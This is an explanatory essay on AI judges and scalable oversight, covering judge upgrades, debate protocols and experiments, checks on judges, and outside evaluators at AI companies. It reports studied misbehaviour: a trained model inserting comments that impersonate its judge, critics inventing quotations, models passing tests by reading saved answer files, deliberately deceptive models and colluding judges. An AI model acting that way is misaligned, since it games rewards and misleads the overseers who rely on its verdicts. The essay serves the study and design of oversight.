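A new judge can change the results even when nothing else has changed. In an earlier example, a judge passed 60% of the answers from a model that got half its questions right. Suppose a new judge accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects 80% of incorrect ones. It would pass 50% of the same model's answers, ten percentage points fewer, even though both judges are right 80% of the time.

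In July 2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* examined what happens when evaluators upgrade an AI judge but keep the answers it judges the same. The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They made 18 comparisons between a judge and the next larger or newer one, using four sets of human-labelled cases.

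Only two of the 18 upgrades brought a statistically reliable gain in accuracy, and both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 with the second smallest. On a set of deliberately misleading cases, this change raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before, and the differences were at most 2.2 percentage points. The largest Qwen3 scored slightly lower than the smallest on two of the four sets, though the gaps could be due to chance. Some sets had only a few hundred cases, so the tests could also have missed small real improvements.

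The best judge depended on the task. When the researchers added two models from other companies, GLM-5.1 was best on the misleading cases (90% accuracy), MiniMax-M2.7 on a broad set of comparisons, and mimo-v2-pro on people's votes between chatbot answers. A schedule that moves every task to the same new judge could therefore improve some verdicts and worsen others.

Upgrades didn't remove known biases either. Reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax models', with the highest MiniMax rate in the newest release, M2.7. Adding harmless padding to an answer affected about 55% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts and about 13% of the MiniMax models'. The study covered only two families in detail, so other upgrades may well do better, but a higher version number isn't enough evidence that a judge has improved.

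Before switching judges, evaluators can have the old and new judges score the same answers, so that they can tell a change in the judge from a change in the model being judged. They should compare individual verdicts as well as overall accuracy, because two judges that are each right 85% of the time could disagree on as many as 30% of pass-or-fail cases if they never make the same mistake. When comparing two models, evaluators should use the same judge, or the same mix of judges, for both, so that neither model benefits from being assigned a more lenient judge.

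Replacing judges gradually also makes a shift in judging standards easier to notice. The EU's audit rules require firms to rotate senior staff in phases rather than change the whole team at once. A designer with three AI judges could likewise replace one at a time and compare the new judge with the other two. If all three changed together, a drop in scores might come from a worse model or from stricter judges, and evaluators would have to go back to the old judges or to cases with known answers to find out which.

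## Debate and what it requires of its judge

Panels and rotation help only if some of the judges can tell good work from bad. When a model's work is too complex for any of them to assess alone, a second model can help by pointing out its flaws. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a training game:

1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer.
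2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from covering for the other.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the models learn that honesty is the best way to win. Neither model has to defend a false answer, because both may give the same one. Many experiments, however, assign one model a wrong answer to test whether the judge notices.

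### A short debate

Irving and colleagues imagine someone asking two models, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, rather than compare every possible destination.

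The same approach can shrink much larger problems. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to split the total, and says that 95 are below 500 and 74 are not. Bob challenges the second figure, which should be 73, and Alice has to split that range too. After ten splits only one number is left, perhaps 527, which Alice has to call prime. The judge only needs to check that the figures add up and that 527 is 17 × 31.

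When debaters locate a disagreement by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, doubling the range adds just one more split. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s logic gates can solve a problem, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

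Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. Two programs with access to the whole image took turns revealing pixels to a judge, which received only six. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the six pixels were chosen at random. Its accuracy fell to 74.4% when the program arguing for a false digit didn't have to commit to one in advance.

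### How a bad judge changes the debaters

The judge in a debate has to decide the last disputed point correctly and base the verdict on it. If Bob makes one moving argument and one misleading one, and Alice exposes the misleading one, Alice should win. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge might still side with Bob because of his moving argument. People also tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe.

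The judge must also have no stake in the result, because the verdict, not the truth, determines a debater's reward. Suppose an honest debater beats a dishonest one 60% of the time when both argue plainly, and a confident style adds nine points to either side's chances. If only the dishonest debater uses that style, the honest one wins just 51% of the time. Each side does better with the confident style whatever the other does, so training will teach both to use it. The honest debater then wins 60% of the time again, since the style helps both sides equally.

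A bias towards a particular conclusion does more damage. Suppose the judge is biased towards passing a product in a safety review, and this adds 30 percentage points to the chances of any debater who calls it safe. If the product is unsafe, a debater who says so wins 30% of the time instead of 60%. Because the models choose their own answers, both will learn to call the product safe, and they won't have the debate that would have exposed the danger.

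Better arguments do not change how a captured judge rules on the cases its captor cares about. Suppose debate raises Judge A's accuracy on ordinary cases from 90% to 97%, and someone captures A for one case in a hundred. Debate then raises A's overall accuracy from 89.1% to 96.0%, which makes A look like a better choice, but A still gets every targeted case wrong.

Debaters can find a judge's weaknesses even when the judge has no motive. When the digit judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were fairly scattered. In debates, the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only light pixels, so the honest one couldn't point to a dark area that would have ruled out an 8.

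In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or another style meant to exploit a cognitive bias. This shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. No single style had a statistically significant effect by itself.

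Liu and colleagues used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have less effect. But training also selects for successful manipulation, and it does so over many more attempts.

### Experiments with weaker judges

The early experiments tested debate on reading comprehension. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that earlier debates of one or two turns had not significantly helped judges. Its own debates, which were longer and let judges ask questions, did help.

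Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI models debate a text that the judge couldn't see. Weaker judges became more accurate, and they did better still when the debaters used the most persuasive of several draft arguments. Human judges without expertise reached up to 88% accuracy, as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) notes. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), by contrast, judges who heard only one adviser agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

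*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports weaker results with AI judges on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. So some of the gain in the hidden-text experiments probably came from judges learning what was in the text rather than judging arguments better.

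*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when debate helps a judge that can already see everything. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with letting the first model defend its solution unopposed. They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

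| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

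Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the three of five pairings that met both conditions, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can easily check both conditions before relying on debate.

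In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) varied the judge while keeping the debaters the same. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The experiment had five versions and 507 human participants, about half of whom began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

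| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Hearing from a single adviser didn't help people at all.

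The improvement for people is less impressive than it looks because they started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random guesses would have improved their accuracy. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that size, a result as far from 50% as theirs would happen by chance about one time in six. People were also less accurate after the debate than any of these AI judges had been before it. But the models' training data probably covered these topics, and they would not have that advantage on a question nobody has answered yet.

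### Training debaters against a weak judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising after its accuracy started to fall. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

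In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. The judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The peak without a critic was 72.6%, and training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them.

This result depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, because the judge preferred longer arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions but learned to quibble with them anyway, because quibbling earned more reward.

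Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic learned to invent quotations and make false accusations in capital letters, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. An extra round of debate can make up for some of a judge's weakness.

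Debate can't fully make up for a judge's weaknesses. In a separate test, a critic trained on the correct answers learned to recognise wrong solutions. When rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, the critic improved only slowly, so persuading this judge was evidently harder than knowing the truth.

### Obfuscated arguments

A strong judge can still reach the wrong verdict if the honest debater can't find the flaw in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano identified this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020 while studying debates between people. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers.

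Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both she and her opponent, Bob, know from a quick test that the number has factors, but finding them would take far too long. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into four ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but Bob can only guess which. If Alice keeps dividing the range Bob picks into four, his chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is less than one in a million.

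*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presented an earlier method that let the honest side win with a manageable amount of computation. But the debaters had to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, so the method lost the advantage of discussing only one disputed point.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice picks one of the smaller claims to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains the size of Bob's error if she is right and loses the same amount if she is wrong. The last round compares Bob's probability with a human judgment.

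In the example, Bob says that the number is almost certainly not prime and gives each range a 75% chance of containing no factor. Alice can't find the factor either. If she picks a range at random and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the rest of the time. On average, she gains nothing from the false argument, even though nobody has found its flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can defeat dishonest arguments on average without much more computation than Alice uses, provided that each step involves only a few claims. For an honest Alice to win, her argument has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, where ρ should be small. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition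 of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a quarter of the favorable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step could make the conclusion completely doubtful. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. It also needs roughly ρᵈ debates to give a useful training signal, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4, and ten billion if ρ is 100.

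The proof assumes that the judge is reliable. It treats human judgment as an "oracle", a source whose answer to any question counts as correct. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which presents a newer protocol, also models human judgment this way.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to relax this assumption. If the judge is wrong on at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which, Irving would let Bob overrule the judge on up to 1% of questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that doesn't depend on any set of verdicts that small.

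The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. A judge that is wrong on 1% of everyday questions could be wrong on most of the strange ones that trained debaters might steer towards. Another problem, raised by a reader of Irving's post, is that all the verdicts relevant to a narrow question might fall within Bob's 1%. Alice could then never win, even when right.

### Who should judge

None of these experiments compares experts with lay people as judges of the same debates. Experts should need shorter debates, because they can settle more technical points themselves, but they are more likely to have firm opinions on the subject or to work for a company with a stake in the verdict. Lay judges avoid some of these problems. Debate helped them in Carro and colleagues' experiment, though Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric could sway them. Asking lay judges how confident they are can identify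 the more reliable verdicts. In Carro and colleagues' data, people were right 61% of the time overall after a debate, and 74% when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

A panel of people did slightly better than individuals. A simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

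Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues told some models to hold a correct belief about the topic and others a mistaken one. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Even when two of the three started with the correct belief, accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved with discussion, from 58% to 64%.

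Other studies of discussion among AI judges are no more encouraging. In *SLMJury* (2026), no group that discussed its verdicts was better than its strongest member working alone at deciding whether answers were correct. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports gains of up to 32 percentage points from pairing weak judges with strong ones, but because records are missing, it is unclear whether the discussion caused them.

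For routine training, a single AI judge is probably the practical choice, as long as it meets Elasky and colleagues' two conditions. For a decision as important as whether to release a dangerous model, it would be safer to have several people from separate organisations read the same debate and vote without conferring. Experts could advise them on technical points, and each side in the debate could challenge that advice.

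### Ability and honesty

Debate lowers the ability a judge needs, but only to a point. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, yet a critic made it a much better judge of them. Qwen3-4B gained nothing from a critic, and debate reduced Gemma-3-4B's accuracy to roughly that of a coin toss. A judge has to be able to check the debaters' claims, because otherwise debate only gives it more claims to accept without checking.

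The judge must still be honest, and its honesty matters more once its verdicts are used for training, because a dishonest judge then trains both debaters to say what it favors. Using more capable debaters doesn't help, since they will learn to do this faster.

Debate can make a dishonest verdict easier to expose, though. If a judge rules that a two-week passport service is too slow for a trip three months away, anyone who reads the debate can see the verdict is wrong. This protection requires someone other than the judge to read the debate. It is weaker when the last disputed point is a matter of opinion, because a captured judge could rule for its captor and say it found that side more convincing.

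## Checking the judge and limiting what its verdict can do

Debate makes a wrong verdict easier to expose, but that helps only if someone checks the verdict before acting on it. Choosing a judge is a separate decision from choosing what its verdict can do unchecked. Capturing Judge A is enough to get a dangerous product released if release requires only A's approval, but not if the product must also pass a safety test that A doesn't control.

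### One judge under different rules

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, kept the judge the same and tested how much the rule for choosing an answer matters. They collected four answers to each question from small language models and compared several rules: taking the first answer, following the majority, or letting an AI judge decide.

Another experiment used a rule that let the judge overrule the majority only with evidence. For questions about a set of documents, the majority answer stood if it appeared word for word in the documents. Otherwise, the judge's choice replaced it if that choice appeared there word for word. If neither appeared, the system could use a newly generated answer that did.

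| Rule | Arithmetic (500 questions) | Documents (300 questions) | Documents, final test (30 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Majority | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge decides | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Judge needs evidence | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

In the final test of 30 questions, the judge alone got three right, the majority six and the evidence rule eight. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The evidence rule overrode the majority on eight questions and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

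Limiting the judge's authority explains only part of the improvement. Four of the eight overrides used a newly generated answer that was not available to the other rules. On arithmetic, the evidence rule did not use the judge's preference at all, and used a newly derived and checked answer if there was one. The arithmetic result therefore supports checking calculations rather than restricting judges.

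The rule limits the damage from a judge's errors, however accurate the judge is. On document questions, the judge can overturn a correct majority answer only if the documents contain the judge's wrong answer and not the correct one. However, the rule also rejects correct answers that paraphrase the documents.

### Hidden test cases and second reviews

A designer can mix cases with known answers in among the real ones and see how the judge rules on them. If a judge is wrong on 2% of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases reveal at least one error is

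1 − 0.98ⁿ

which reaches 95% at 149 cases. Equally, an auditor who checks 149 cases and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the judge is wrong less than 2% of the time. Rarer errors need many more checks:

| Share of cases the judge gets wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding an error | Chance that 149 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14% |
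| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1.5% |

A captured judge that errs only on one targeted case in 10,000 would therefore almost certainly pass an audit of 149 cases. If the judge also makes honest mistakes, the auditor must tell them apart from the errors that serve the captor. If Judge A were captured for one case in a hundred, an audit of 299 cases would probably include a targeted case, but it would also find about 30 honest mistakes.

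Choosing which verdicts to check by what is at stake works better than choosing them at random. A designer can review every verdict that would allow the release of a dangerous product and only a few of the routine ones. To test for favouritism, the designer can submit the same evidence twice under different companies' names and compare the verdicts.

Good hidden cases take effort to write, and they stop working if the judge learns to recognise them. Second reviews of real verdicts avoid the recognition problem, because the reviewer can choose the cases after the judge has ruled. They take more work, though, since a trusted reviewer has to work out each answer. Reviewers also miss errors. If a reviewer overlooks 30% of the judge's errors, the number of checks needed in the 2% example rises from 149 to 213. If the reviewer is blind to the same errors as the judge, no number of checks will reveal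 them.

Second reviews can also deter misconduct, as the back-checks in Gujarat probably did. If a false pass is worth $10,000 to a judge and reviewers examine 5% of verdicts, the penalty for being caught has to exceed $200,000. An AI judge with fixed weights won't respond to a penalty, although its owner might.

### Fixed tests and unseen cases

A program can detect some simple faults before the judge sees the case. In Wahi's prompt-rewriting system, one model proposed a change and an AI judge graded it, but neither could apply it. Before the judge graded a change, a program checked that it was small, didn't tell the model to read files or run commands, and left the prompt working. The judge couldn't reverse the program's rejection of a change.

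The need for such checks became clear when an early version of the system replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 each time. Those scores happened to be closer to human scores than the original judge's were, so the system selected the broken prompt as an improvement.

Over about 50 rounds, the system's fixed rules rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had already passed both the program and the AI judge, but the system undid them after it reran its tests and got worse results. In one case, the pass rate fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others broke a limit on examples that was stricter than the one the proposing model had been told to follow, so they may have been harmless. The count doesn't measure how many bad changes got through.

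Fixed checks take almost no compute. In one round with 100 test cases, proposing and grading a change took about 15,000 tokens (short pieces of text), while rerunning the tests took about 45 million, so it makes sense to run the fixed checks first. But they catch only what someone thought to look for, and can miss a harmful instruction in unfamiliar wording.

Keeping some cases out of training helps show whether a system has really improved or only adapted to its training cases. Wahi's system reported only the overall pass rate on these unseen cases, so that the model proposing changes couldn't learn from individual failures. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and 10.5 on 19 unseen ones. Wahi considers this good evidence of real improvement, but the rise on unseen cases amounts to only two cases.

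Unseen cases also don't reveal the judge's own errors if the same judge scores them, so they need known answers or a different judge.

A test case that no model should be able to pass can expose cheating. One of Wahi's contract tests mistakenly required the model to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Models that scored 100% had passed this case because they had found saved files with the answers. Without access to those files, the score was 68.1%. Wahi now includes impossible cases deliberately, although a model that cheats carefully could fail them on purpose.

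### Escalating uncertain cases

A judge can rule on the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a stronger judge or a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to set the confidence threshold, λ, so that

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The designer chooses α, the acceptable rate of disagreement, and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails because the labelled cases were unrepresentative. The procedure is as follows:

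1. People label a few hundred cases, typically 500.
2. Starting from a very high threshold, the method calculates an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people above that threshold.
3. It lowers the threshold for as long as the limit stays at or below α.

This works with any reasonable measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves more cases undecided. AI judges tend to overstate their confidence. Jung and colleagues therefore had the judge imitate several human raters, using examples of their choices, and lowered its confidence when the imitations disagreed. This more than halved the gap between GPT-4's confidence and how often it agreed with people on one set of chatbot answers.

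On another set, the target was 85% agreement with a δ of 10%. Cheap models judged each case first, and GPT-4 took only the cases they were unsure about. The system met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. But the system gave verdicts on only 63% of cases. With a million cases, people would have to decide about 370,000, and even if the system met its target, they could disagree with up to 95,000 of the automatic verdicts.

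The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, though it still held when the new answers came from different models. It covers only average agreement with people, not correctness. A captured judge can report high confidence in its false verdicts, and a few such verdicts would barely change the average.

An honest judge can also be confidently wrong. In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, Sarkar (2026) tested how well judges could tell whether cryptoasset advertisements met UK financial standards. One system used a keyword counter first and passed an advertisement to a language model only when the counter's confidence was low. Sarkar added reassuring phrases to advertisements that broke the rules. On one standard, the counter was then wrong with high confidence every time, so the system scored 0%, although the language model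 alone scored 92%.

Sending every case to the language model wouldn't have been safe either, because on another standard the added phrases cut its accuracy from 74% to 27%. These percentages are rough, since only 28 advertisements were altered in all. A sensible precaution is to also send a random share of the confident verdicts for review.

### Estimating results from an imperfect judge

Sometimes an evaluator needs only a model's overall failure rate, not the right verdict on every answer. An evaluator who knows the judge's two error rates can calculate this rate from the share of answers the judge flags as failures.

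Suppose the judge flags 12% of answers and catches 80% of failures. The failure rate is 9.3% if the judge wrongly flags 5% of good answers, but 5.6% if it wrongly flags 8%. When failures are rare, a small uncertainty about the false alarm rate makes a big difference to the estimated failure rate.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use a small set of human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two error rates. They find the failure rate that best fits all the human and AI labels while keeping the judge's error rates within those ranges. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the estimate's mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. Estimating the rate separately for cases where the judge was more and less confident reduced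 the error by up to about 30%.

If a range excludes the judge's true error rate, the estimate can stay wrong even after the judge gives many more verdicts. The method also assumes that the human-labelled cases are representative. A captured judge could stay within both ranges and still pass the one answer its captor cares about, because the ranges limit how often the judge errs but not how much harm an error does.

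### Appeals

Appeals let a second judge focus on disputed cases, which the parties identify. But people appeal refusals, not approvals, so appeals can make a system more lenient.

Suppose a judge rules on 900 good products and 100 bad ones and is wrong 10% of the time on each. It refuses 90 good products and approves 10 bad ones. If everyone whose product was refused appeals to an independent judge of the same accuracy, the second judge approves 81 of the good products but also 9 more bad ones. The number of bad products approved almost doubles, from 10 to 19, and the second judge has 180 cases to decide.

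Letting outsiders challenge approvals would correct some of this imbalance, but they would need access to the evidence. An appeal would also help little if the second judge is a copy of the first.

### Rewarding judges without known answers

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. It pays each judge according to how its report relates to other judges' reports. Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, give the example of customers rating a plumber. A customer gets $1.54 if their report and another customer's are both positive, $2.62 if both are negative, and nothing if they differ.

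After good work, a customer thinks another customer is 87% likely to have had good work too. After bad work, that falls to 39%. If the other customer reports honestly, the expected payments are:

| Customer's experience | Positive report | Negative report |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Reporting honestly earns a customer a dollar more in both cases. But if all the customers agree to report negatively whatever happens, each gets $2.62 every time, compared with an average of about $1.40 for reporting honestly.

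Comparing each report with several others makes collusion harder, but Jurca and Faltings proved that if more than half of the reporters collude, no payment scheme can make honesty a colluder's best choice regardless of what the other colluders do. In their simulations, the cost of preventing collusion rose steeply once the scheme had to withstand collusion by more than about a third of the reporters. Even these results rely on everyone outside the colluding group being honest.

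Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to AI. A small model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, both before and after seeing another participant's answer. The participant whose answer it saw scores

log P(after) − log P(before)

An answer that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 scores 0.69, and one that lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1 scores −0.69. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it using scores from a 135-million-parameter model. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. A weak model may work well for scoring because its predictions depend more on the answers it sees, so a misleading answer harms them more.

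Collusion remains a problem. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. With a smaller scoring model, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. Peer prediction also rewards judges for reporting what they believe, which doesn't help if they all share the same mistaken belief. The scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge.

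Adding peer prediction to spot checks may not reduce the number of checks needed. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, for a wide range of peer-prediction methods, spot checks alone need no more known answers than the two combined. One reason is that peer prediction can reward judges for coordinating on an easy answer, and the checks then have to outweigh that reward. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) offers a way to compare the two approaches by measuring the share of cases a designer would have to check to match a given peer-prediction scheme. If that share is 20% and checks are easy to do, checking is probably the simpler choice.

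### Who checks the checkers

Every check so far depends on someone who wrote the test, labelled the cases or reviewed the verdict, and that person might also be wrong or dishonest. In his Nobel lecture on this problem, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) contrasts the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought guards couldn't be trusted either, with Plato, who thought it absurd that guardians should need guarding.

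Reviewing the judge, and then reviewing the reviewers, adds little cost if each level rechecks only a small fraction of the cases from the level below. Suppose a judge rules on 10,000 cases, a reviewer rechecks 1,000 of them, a second reviewer rechecks 100 of those, and so on down to a single case. The four levels of review cover 1,111 cases in total, which adds about 11% to the cost if every check costs the same. If each level instead used experts who cost ten times as much per case as those below, each level would cost as much as the original judging.

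The regress also matters less when checking takes less skill than judging. An expert may need days to find a flaw in a large program, but once the expert has written an input that crashes the program, anyone can run it and confirm the crash. A refusal is easier to check than an approval, because a judge can demonstrate a flaw but usually can't demonstrate that there are none.

Planted flaws are useful for checking a judge's approvals because planting a flaw is often easier than finding one. The person who planted it already knows the right verdict, so they don't need to be a better judge than the one being tested. Planted flaws could also give a judge a reason to look carefully, if its reward depends on reporting them. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) shows more generally when a contract can give monitors the right incentives, even if monitoring takes effort and only the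 monitor knows what it saw.

If judges check one another in a circle, no final checker is needed, but collusion becomes easier because each judge has some power over the judge that checks it. It is better to end the chain with a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as running the program. Wahi admits that the AI judge grading the changes has the same faults as other AI judges, but the system could tolerate them because it measured the effect of each change and could undo the change.

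A decision about whether to release a dangerous model has few of these advantages. Nobody knows the correct verdict in advance, there may be no similar cases to sample, and a mistake may be impossible to undo. The people who check such a decision must be trustworthy, so it matters a great deal who chooses them, who pays them and what they are allowed to see.

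## Choosing outside evaluators for AI companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside the companies to assess their models and safety practices. These embedded evaluators can examine training records, unreleased models and internal tests that outside testers seldom see. Pressure for this access grew after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

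No law required this, so each company chose its own judges. Both chose METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR got its widest access at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR's team has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

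Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which means they shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

Accenture's financial ties make it a less independent evaluator of Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a verdict that slowed adoption could hurt the rest of its business.

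OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four evaluators, each with a different task. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
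| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
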